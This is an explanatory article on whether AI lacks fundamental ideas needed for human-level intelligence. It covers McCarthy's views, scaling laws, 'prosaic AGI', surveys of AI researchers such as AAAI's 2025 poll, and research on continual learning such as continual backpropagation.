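# Missing ideas in AI and how soon researchers expect them to be found

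## What does it mean to say that AI lacks fundamental ideas?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. Since the field began in the 1940s and 1950s, many of its researchers have aimed to build machines as capable as human beings. They still disagree about whether existing methods could achieve this with enough computing power and effort, or whether the field needs ideas that nobody has had yet.

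John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named the field, thought AI needed new ideas. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers, he wrote that "most AI researchers believe that new fundamental ideas are required" to reach human-level intelligence, and that therefore nobody can predict when it will arrive. He acknowledged that a few people hoped to reach it by writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts.

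### Opinion, truth and dates

McCarthy's sentence combines three claims, about what researchers believe, whether they are right, and what that implies about dates. A reader can accept any one of them without accepting the others, and each needs its own evidence.

McCarthy cited no poll to show what AI researchers believed, and he warned at the top of his text that not all of its opinions were consensus among them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and others have since surveyed researchers directly on the question.

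A majority of researchers can still be wrong. They know their own methods well, which gives their opinion some weight, but none of them has seen what a method does at a thousand times its present size. The claim that ideas are missing also depends on when it is made, because it refers to the methods of a given year. McCarthy was writing mainly about programs and databases that people composed by hand. He also considered neural networks, the ancestors of today's systems. In a set of slides on human-level AI, he asked whether more of the same would do it, gave bigger neural networks as one example, and answered no. But the networks that people argue about now rest on designs that researchers invented after 2007. His claim may have been true when he made it and may be false today, if researchers have since found the ideas he was waiting for.

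Drawing a conclusion about dates from the claim that ideas are missing requires an extra premise, that nobody can forecast when a new idea will come. McCarthy had given a reason for this premise as early as 1974: until the conceptual breakthroughs happen, nobody can estimate what programs people will have to write. That seems a fair reason to think nobody can name the year, but it does not show that no range of dates deserves more confidence than any other. People can use probability theory to give sensible odds on events they cannot date, such as earthquakes. Unpredictable also does not mean distant. McCarthy wrote "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years" in the same slides, so his claim that ideas are missing does not imply that human-level AI is far off.

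### How developers build a current system

Most of the argument today is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts these numbers.

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run the network over an enormous collection of text and have it predict each successive token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network assigns a probability to every possible token. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The program then adjusts all the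 weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Developers don't program in the rules of grammar or the facts of chemistry, because the network learns whatever helps it predict the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, says that pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

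A pre-trained model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. Sometimes the reward reflects which of several answers people preferred. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer itself, so practice requires little human effort. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond the human level, reports that these later stages have begun to use more computing power than pre-training.

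A model can also use extra computation when it answers. Developers train it to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving its final answer, so that it uses more computation on hard questions than on easy ones. They also add software that lets the model search the web, run code or operate a computer. The model's weights stay fixed throughout this use, unless the developer trains it again.

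Scaling means giving the same kind of method more computing power, data or parameters. Over the ranges researchers have measured, prediction error tends to follow an approximate power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same proportion. Scaling is appealing because this regularity lets a company estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying for it. The larger model's abilities are harder to estimate, and Genewein and colleagues list this as the main uncertainty about scaling. They also note cases where simple scaling laws fail.

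Whether AI lacks fundamental ideas also depends on the goal those ideas are needed for. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. Genewein and colleagues require median human performance on most cognitive tasks. McCarthy wanted programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, argues that current systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on standard tests does not entail general intelligence. If Chen and colleagues have the right standard, existing methods were enough and the dispute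 about missing ideas is over, but it remains open under a more demanding standard.

### Other things that could be missing

A system can fall short of people for reasons that have little to do with ideas, such as costing too much to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. If cost is the only obstacle, the system lacks scale, which steady improvements in chips and software would supply.

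Some gaps in what AI can do come from missing data rather than missing ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that language models do worse in languages that are rare in their training text. The obvious remedy is more text in those languages. Other gaps are engineering problems. A language model on its own cannot look up this morning's news, but developers know how to connect it to a search engine.

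It is harder to tell whether unreliability is a symptom of a missing idea. Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, gets each step right 99% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that one error ruins the job. It will finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time, or about 90% of the time if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to the end of 2025, describes agents that simple errors could derail in this way. A bigger model or better training data might fix the problem, or it might persist until somebody finds a new way for a system to notice and repair its own mistakes.

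AI lacks a fundamental idea if the current kind of method would still fall short with all the computing power, data and engineering anyone could want. One possible missing idea is a method for continual learning, which means acquiring lasting skills during use without losing old ones. A person who spends a year in a job gets better at it, whereas a model with fixed weights has to rely on notes and records that its developers feed back to it. Perhaps longer notes and larger models will close that gap. If they never would, however much money went into them, the field lacks a method for continual learning. Nobody can run that experiment in full, which is a large part of why researchers still disagree.

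Scaling could hit a limit for reasons other than a missing idea. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a study from Stanford's hundred-year project on AI according to which scaling is hitting limits. Such a limit could come from a shortage of money, electricity or data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade, but they think that training on self-generated experience, in simulations and in the real world, may get around this shortage. A limit to scaling would point to a missing idea only if the method itself stopped producing improvements even when resources were plentiful.

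### How large a change counts as an idea?

People could know exactly what AGI requires and still disagree about whether to call it an idea. Genewein and colleagues estimate three trends behind recent progress. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment in them grows about 2.5-fold, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold. The product, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold annual gain in "effective compute". The first two trends are plainly scaling. But better methods alone would contribute a factor of 3⁵, or 243, over five years, and somebody had to think of each of them, though people often describe the whole gain as scaling. Most of these methods were small changes that added up, and few were breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current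 language models.

Chains of thought are a good borderline case. Language models already existed, and reinforcement learning was decades old, when developers used it to train the models to reason at length. The models became much better at mathematics, programming and science. Researchers will disagree about whether this was a new idea or a clever combination of old ones.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the current approach from "paradigm shifts". They count continual learning, much longer working memory and better training for decisions in interactive settings as evolutions, because large numbers of researchers are already working on them with the most advanced models. A paradigm shift would be something like a new architecture or a new way of training. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach is insufficient for human-level AGI, and they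 say that some of the evolutions will be necessary. They don't say this of paradigm shifts, which they expect mainly if the evolutions reach their limits. Whether their view implies that AI lacks fundamental ideas depends on whether continual learning counts as one, so two researchers who agree on every technical step to AGI could still give opposite answers to that question in a survey.

McCarthy instead judged by efficiency. He held that whenever computers need a great deal of computation to do as well as people, their designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. Chess programs played at grandmaster level by 2007, but he thought they still lacked an idea. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, had made up for it with many millions of times as much computation. He even thought that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough for human-level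 intelligence, if only people knew how to program them. By his measure, the fundamental ideas would still be missing even if an AGI existed but needed a whole data centre to run. That is a respectable scientific standard, but it is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because an inefficient AGI could be built before those ideas are found. An idea matters to the date if AGI can't be built without it.

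### AGI without new ideas

Such an idea may not be needed. In 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, used the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI that would replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. In practical terms, he meant that people could already write down some code and say that it might work, if someone ran it with enough computing power and adjusted the settings for long enough.

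Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that required researchers to understand how thinking works. He also guessed that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way AGI might work could have given the same family of methods a 10 to 20% chance. These estimates are modest enough that McCarthy could well be right. Christiano wanted to show that the case was likely enough for safety researchers to prepare for it, and they could start at once because the methods already existed.

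His definition rules out new insight into the nature of intelligence, but it allows any number of new details about how to design and train a network. An AGI that needed a better form of memory could still be prosaic if researchers found that memory by trial and error. So a researcher can believe, without contradiction, that today's methods are insufficient and that AGI will come without a new fundamental idea.

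Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, goes further. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he restated his "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which he has held since 2017. He argues that cleverness, techniques and the feeling that "we need a new method to do something" matter very little compared with seven basic inputs. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a written commentary on the interview, lists computing power, data, and the quality and distribution of the data first. Genewein and colleagues point out, however, that naive brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems. Even chess programs, which McCarthy thought so wasteful, depend on tricks that reduce the search. Amodei could accept this and reply that such tricks will be found along the way once the inputs are in place. The two sides would then disagree more about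 how hard ideas are to find than about whether they are needed.

The underlying disagreement is about whether people must understand a mechanism of intelligence before a program can have it. McCarthy assumed that programs have the abilities whose mechanisms their designers "understand well enough to put in programs." This is close to a truism for software that people write by hand, and it implies that progress in AI depends on progress in the theory of intelligence. But trained models can have abilities that their designers do not understand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that answer PhD-level science questions as well as experts in the subject, although their inner workings remain poorly understood. This removes one reason for thinking that people must find the mechanisms AGI needs before it can be built, though it does not prove that training will find them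 all.

Christiano also said that powerful AI is much more likely to be prosaic if it comes relatively soon. This reasoning is good as long as fundamental ideas usually take a long time to find.

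## Do most AI researchers think that ideas are missing?

The figure people usually cite, 76%, comes from a survey by AAAI, a scientific society whose members work on many kinds of AI. In March 2025, the society published a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, led by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM. The panel also surveyed AAAI's wider community and received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About 20% were students, and a little over half were in North America.

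In its chapter on AGI, the panel reported that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) quotes this result and another from the same chapter, that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. However, 70% opposed a pause in AGI research, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

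### How many people the 76% stands for

Press reports usually treat the figure as 76% of 475 people, but respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in a physical world. If the share who chose the AGI questions was in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered them. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on 76% would be five to seven percentage points, too small for chance alone to explain the majority.

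Self-selection is a bigger worry, because people chose whether to take the survey and which parts to answer. The introduction to AAAI's report gives no response rate, and the chapters on embodied AI and on perception both warn readers to keep the self-selection in mind. It's hard to tell which way it would bias the AGI answers, since people who think AGI is near and people who are tired of hearing about it both have a reason to respond.

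The second group seems to have been well represented. Among those who answered the questions on perception, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. The question didn't ask whether the public overestimates or underestimates AI, but *AI Perception vs. Reality* takes the answer to mean that AI is overblown. Most respondents probably meant this, since 74% also agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research.

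### Where the 84% comes from

A second, larger figure often appears alongside the first. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that the AAAI survey found that 84% of AI professionals think neural networks alone are insufficient for AGI, but it gives neither the wording of the question nor the number of people who answered it. Two journalists describe the same result without a number. Jones writes in *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence* that the "vast majority" of members said neural networks alone would not be enough, and Brodsky writes in *Beyond big models* that most of the researchers surveyed thought so about deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. So AAAI probably did ask about this and find that a large majority held this view, but the exact figure of 84% needs a better source than a trade website.

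The report's chapter on reasoning has a related result that is easier to check. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logical relationships, such as "if it is a cat, it is a mammal", instead of learned connection strengths. Of the respondents, 61.8% said at least 50%, and the other 38.2% said 25% or less. About 260 people answered questions on this theme, and 79% of them said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so many may have worked on the techniques they were asked about. The percentage is also ambiguous, since it could refer to lines of code, computing time or the importance of each part.

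Even if the 84% figure is right, it is weak evidence that ideas are missing, because symbolic AI is an old idea. Jones points to AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that combines a neural network with symbolic methods and reliably solves problems from mathematics Olympiads, which are competitions for talented school students. A language model that runs a program to check its own arithmetic is also more than a neural network alone. A researcher could agree that neural networks need to be combined with other methods and still believe that all of those methods already exist. But Jones reports that combining neural networks and symbolic AI into an all-purpose system is a formidable challenge, and perhaps that would take a new idea.

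### What the press did to the question

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said that 76% of the 475 researchers doubted "the scaling up of large language models". It called the respondents industry experts, although only 19% of them worked in corporate research. The Decoder referred to language models in its headline but to existing AI systems in its text. Fortune (2025) kept the original wording but presented it as support for Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". TechSpot said the question was about more computing power and data for current models.

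"Current AI approaches" covers more than language models. It could include game-playing systems that learn by reinforcement, robots that learn by trial and error, and the logic-based solvers that AAAI's members have worked on for decades. Someone who doubts that scaling any current approach would produce AGI must also doubt that scaling language models would, so the rewording does not misrepresent the respondents' opinion. But readers who are told that language models won't scale to AGI may suppose that the experts have another existing method in mind, when the respondents doubted all of them.

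The phrase "dead end" goes further, because it implies that the method has to be abandoned. Landymore also used it in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, which quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to AAAI's report, calling the vast investments in scaling misplaced. A method can be insufficient on its own and still be most of what AGI needs, and nobody asked the respondents whether large language models would be part of an eventual AGI.

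### Why doubting scaling is weaker than thinking an idea is missing

Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance that scaling current methods will be enough for AGI, a 45% chance that AGI will also need improvements of a kind people are already working on, such as better memory, and a 25% chance that it will need a fundamental idea nobody has had. She answers "unlikely" to AAAI's question, because 30% is less than half. That puts her in the 76%, and headline writers count her among those who think the industry is taking the wrong approach. But she gives a 75% chance that no fundamental idea is missing.

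The survey can't show how many respondents resemble her. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of how people forecast AGI, describes whether scaling is enough as "arguably the central disagreement" in the subject, and finds that the doubters hold a wide range of views. Some researchers expect that targeted innovations will be enough, such as improved architectures, new training methods or a better combination of neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Others would give AAAI the same answer but think that the field needs wholly new approaches.

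The words "scaling up" and "current approaches" leave further room for interpretation. Genewein and colleagues count further training, extra computation when answering and supporting software as part of today's paradigm, but in early 2025 a respondent might reasonably have left some of these out. AAAI's own chapter on reasoning treats "large reasoning models" as research in progress. If a respondent pictured only bigger pre-training runs, the answer "unlikely" is consistent with the rapid improvement that came from training models to reason, and with a forecast that more improvements like it will be enough.

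For these reasons, the share of respondents who thought that AGI needed an undiscovered idea was probably no higher than 76%, and it could have been much lower. Almost everyone who thought so should have answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The exceptions might be people who expected larger versions of today's systems to find the missing idea, since they could have answered "likely".

*Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a paper from the US-based Computing Research Association, describes opinion more cautiously. Drawing on roundtable discussions with senior AAAI members, it says that "some researchers" have begun to suggest that the current paradigm alone won't be enough for many of the field's goals. It adds that the successor to a dominant paradigm is often obvious only in retrospect. If so, researchers may report in surveys that something is missing long before anyone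 can say what it is.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 experts how far they agreed that "Existing ML [machine learning] paradigms can produce AGI", and 27% agreed. Because the statement is about paradigms instead of scale, people who expect a series of improvements within the present paradigm could agree with it. The low level of agreement is therefore better evidence of belief in a missing idea than anything in AAAI's survey.

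It still doesn't mean that 73% disagreed, because the five-point scale had a neutral middle. The average response was 2.54, about halfway between "disagree" and "neutral". Field also set a high bar by defining AGI as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. A researcher might think that existing paradigms can match an ordinary professional but not the best scientists. But the definition doesn't require a machine to do household chores or get on with colleagues, which may have made some respondents more likely to agree.

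### Two older surveys

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers in 2012 and 2013 where human-level AI would come from. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025), reports answers from 170 of the 549 people invited (31%). The respondents were 43 of the 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 of the 111 participants in two conferences on AGI, 26 of the 250 members of the Greek association for AI, and 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The sample was larger than in most earlier polls, but over two-fifths of it came from the conferences on AGI.

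Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could pick several from a list. Cognitive science, the study of how minds work, came first with 48%. Integrated cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole artificial mind, and algorithms discovered in the brain each got 42%. Neural networks followed with 40%, faster hardware with 37% and large datasets with about 36%, while logic-based systems got 21%. About a third chose methods that were "currently completely unknown".

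That last answer is the most direct measure of belief in missing ideas in any of these surveys, and it falls well short of a majority. But respondents were choosing what might contribute most, and some could have left out unknown methods simply because there is little to say about them. The ranking was also a poor guide to the next decade of progress. Neural networks, hardware and data, which together made large language models possible, came fourth, fifth and sixth. The respondents may still turn out to be right about cognitive science, since the question was about human-level AI and not about the next decade.

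By 2022 scaling had become a serious proposal, and a team of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with language, asked their colleagues about it in the NLP Community Metasurvey. The survey ran in May and June, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) gives results for 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents gave their own opinion and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, which is why it was called a metasurvey.

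One statement was that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% of respondents agreed, though on average they had guessed that 47% would.

In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent research had moved the field towards AGI in some significant way, although the organisers deliberately left AGI undefined. So respondents weren't sceptical about progress in general, and someone can consistently think that larger models are a step towards AGI but won't get there alone. The mistaken guesses also show that people who work in a field full-time can be 30 percentage points wrong about what their colleagues think, perhaps because the advocates of scaling were louder or better funded. That is a reason for caution over McCarthy's remark about what most researchers believed,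 which rested on the same kind of impression, and over the consensus that Genewein and colleagues report, which is also a judgement about the field rather than a count.

### Who counts as a researcher?

There is no complete list of AI researchers from which to establish what most of them think. For their survey of researchers' hopes and worries, O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 people who had put their names to AI-related papers since 2020, and invited 99,516 of them. They analysed 4,260 responses and give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They believe it is the largest survey of its kind. Compared with that population, AAAI's 475 people are a small and particular group, mostly academics who belong to a society with long experience of symbolic methods.

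Academics and company researchers could differ for good reasons. The companies that build the largest models see results before anyone else, and their staff can run experiments that no university can afford. They also benefit financially if people believe that scaling works. O’Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. This applies to academics too, though less strongly. A professor with a small computing budget is more likely to make a major contribution if AGI depends on a clever idea than if it depends on a bigger data centre.

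There is little evidence on whether academics and people in industry differ on this. In Field's survey, academics gave the statement that existing paradigms can produce AGI an average of 2.40 out of 5, and people in industry gave it 2.29. Industry was slightly more doubtful, though the public statements of AI company executives might suggest the opposite. But the gap of 0.11 is not evidence of a real difference, because only about 16% of the sample, fewer than 20 people, worked in industry. The industry category is also broad, since it can include anyone from people who train the largest models to people who maintain a shop's recommendation software.

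The clearer division was between both of those groups and researchers who work on AI safety, whose average was 3.57. That average is unreliable because there were only about ten of them, mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. But the direction of the difference makes sense, since people who think today's methods could produce AGI have more reason to go into safety research, and people in safety research spend more time with arguments for that view. A survey that recruited heavily from safety researchers would find much less belief in missing ideas than AAAI did. None of these surveys reports separate results for people who train the most advanced models, whose opinions readers would probably most like to know.

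The surveys are also getting old. O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026 but collected their answers in June and July 2024. In December 2025, AAAI revisited its chapter on AGI in a video discussion between three of the chapter's contributors and Rossi, but AIhub's announcement, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), does not mention a new poll. No one appears to have asked a comparable group AAAI's question since the advances of 2026. Field warns that rapid progress may invalidate results only a few years old, and notes that the release of ChatGPT had already shifted researchers' views.

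How far opinion has moved since then probably depends on why people doubted scaling. When Brodsky interviewed Rossi about the AAAI survey, Rossi gave the example of some models that could solve Olympiad problems but still fail at arithmetic any schoolchild could do. A better model can remove doubts like these, because they rest on the mistakes of particular models. A researcher who doubted scaling because a model's weights stay fixed after training would have less reason to change her mind, since a larger model's weights stay fixed too.

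## Is the ability to keep learning missing?

A language model's weights stay fixed, often for months at a time, while people use it, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), a study of one method for updating models.

The main obstacle to changing them is technical. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a developer simply continues training a network on new data, the data usually affect it too much or too little. When there is a lot of new data, developers most often throw the old network away and start again with a fresh one, which they train on everything collected so far. For a large language model this can cost millions of dollars. Developers also have reasons to be careful. *Teaching AI to learn*, a 2026 article in the AI magazine Transformer, points out that malicious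 users could make a model racist if it learned from every conversation. It also reports a warning from the computer scientist Yejin Choi that earlier safety tests may not be valid for a model that keeps learning.

A model with fixed weights can still use new information in its context, the text available to it while it answers. If a user pastes in three edited paragraphs, the model can copy their style in a fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning. The network computes temporary numbers for each token it reads and uses them to predict the next one. The weights don't change, so a new session without that text starts from the same point. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones.

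### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn new ones

A network trained on one task and then another often loses the first skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because both skills depend on the same weights, and training on the second task reduces errors only on that task, even if it changes weights that the first task depends on. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that researchers therefore usually train networks on a fixed or randomly mixed set of data instead of a sequence of tasks. A system that learns from events as they happen doesn't get its data in random order, though it can rehearse by training again on saved examples.

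*CLaaS* (2026), a paper on models that learn while in use, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. If that trend holds for the largest models, scaling alone won't solve the problem.

Dohare and colleagues studied loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. A network could in principle remember everything and still have this problem. They found that during long training many units become dormant, or hardly ever active, while others become similar to each other. That leaves the network with less variety to build new skills from.

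### How continual backpropagation works

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how much each weight contributed to a network's error, so that training can adjust the weight. The weights start at small random values, which makes the units different from one another. Ordinary training tends to remove this variety. Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which restores a little variety throughout training by replacing the least useful units with new random ones.

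After each ordinary adjustment of the weights, the algorithm updates a usefulness score, *u*, for every unit between the network's input and output:

*u* ← 0.99 × *u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|

Here |*h*| is the size of the unit's current output, and Σ|*w*| is the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit scores highly if it is often strongly active and has strong connections to the next layer. Suppose a unit with a score of 0.6 has an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights whose sizes add up to 2. The product of |*h*| and Σ|*w*| is 1, so the unit's new score is 0.604. A unit that is briefly inactive keeps most of its score.

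The algorithm then checks whether a unit is due for replacement. It considers only units that have existed for more than a set number of updates, such as 100 or 1,000, because a new unit needs time to become useful. In each layer, it multiplies the number of these mature units by a tiny replacement rate and adds the result to a running total. When the total reaches 1, it replaces the layer's lowest-scoring mature unit. In one experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the rate was 0.00001, so the total grew by about 0.005 per update and reached 1 after about 200 updates.

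The algorithm replaces the unit by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. Removing the old unit does little damage because it contributed little. The new unit doesn't affect the network's answers until training changes its outgoing weights. The algorithm also resets the unit's score and age to zero and subtracts 1 from the running total.

Dohare and colleagues first tested this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They paired up its 1,000 categories to make a long sequence of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 small training images and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning. With ordinary backpropagation, networks got up to 88% right on early tasks,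 but by the 2,000th task they did little or no better than a simple linear network. Continual backpropagation prevented this decline and did best of all the methods. However, L2 regularization, an old technique that penalises large weights, also kept a network improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to classify images from five categories, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage the researchers compared it with a fresh network trained on the same categories. The earlier training improved accuracy at first but reduced it beyond 40 categories, and at 100 the older network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one. Continual backpropagation eliminated this loss.

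The worst failure came in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot had to learn to walk forwards quickly, using a standard algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every time, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. With continual backpropagation and slight L2 regularization, the robot kept improving through all 50 million steps. It also adapted when the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps.

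These experiments are good evidence that ordinary training can make a network lose its ability to learn and that a modest change can prevent this. They are weaker evidence about language models, which Dohare and colleagues could not study systematically because a single training run costs so much. The researchers also note that the loss may not occur when the number of tasks is small, so a company that updates its model a few times a year might never encounter it. The experiments did not address catastrophic forgetting, because the researchers tested each ImageNet network only on its current task, and in the second experiment they kept training the network on all the old categories.

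### Sutton and Javed's case for lifelong learning

Richard Sutton, one of the paper's authors, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning and wrote "The Bitter Lesson", a well-known essay in favour of general methods that use growing computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left the company Keen in July 2026 to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

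Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, explained their reasons that summer in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They start from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Any agent's knowledge is therefore approximate, and the agent has to keep correcting it throughout its life. They also call synthetic data, which developers generate to train models, "a big mistake".

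*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, a conference paper, treats the agent as part of the environment it has to learn about. Such an agent is limited relative to its environment, however large its capacity. This is the paper's response to the objection that a larger model would be a better approximation and would need less correction.

Sutton and Javed make a good case that fixed knowledge goes out of date, but it doesn't follow that the weights have to change. A model could read this year's tax rules in its context, much as an accountant looks them up. Their argument is stronger for skills that are hard to write down, and for robots, which can face far more kinds of situations than a system that handles only text. Shibhansh Dohare, the lead author of the *Nature* paper, told Transformer that many academics have robots in mind when they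 discuss continual learning, while commentators on social media think only of language models.

Sutton thinks that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but the *Nature* experiments didn't measure forgetting, so they can't confirm this. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his proposed design for a complete agent in which every component learns continually. The agent also learns a separate step size for each weight, which sets how far a correction moves that weight. In principle, this could protect old skills if the weights they depend on came to change slowly. Sutton says that language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, but he believes he already has some of the ideas needed for the rest.

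### An employee who never improves

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, came to think continual learning was missing after he tried to use language models in his own work. In a June essay on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he said he had probably spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him write. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but rewriting a model's instructions never improved it nearly as much.

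Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When the first student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next, who has never played either. He thinks no instructions could be good enough, because people learn an instrument by practising it. He acknowledged that models pick up his preferences within a session, but they lose them when it ends. Software can summarise the session, but he found that a coding model would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary omitted the reason for it.

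Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. According to *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), a copy of his December essay, either models will soon learn on the job by themselves or AGI is not imminent. He also wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

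Patel's experience shows that a capable model can still make a poor employee. It doesn't show that fixing this requires a new way of learning, and several of his readers thought existing methods would be enough.

### Long contexts, notes and frequent retraining

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied in his newsletter Interconnects that developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Patel later described how this might work in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep all six months of experience in its context. By January 2026, several companies offered contexts of one to two million tokens.

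Patel's main objection is that this needs too much memory. He calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes of temporary numbers for each token in its context. A million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. He estimates that an hour of video is around a million tokens, so six months of watching a screen for 40 hours a week would produce about a billion tokens and take over 300 terabytes. Text would take far less. Patel accepts that engineers have several working ideas for compressing this memory, and he doesn't think the architecture is the fundamental obstacle to continual learning.

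Developers could instead retrain the model often. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, commented under Patel's June essay that companies might add a round of training every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. They can do this cheaply with low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. *Transformer* says each set needs only as much memory as a short phone video, but the technique can't handle large changes in skill.

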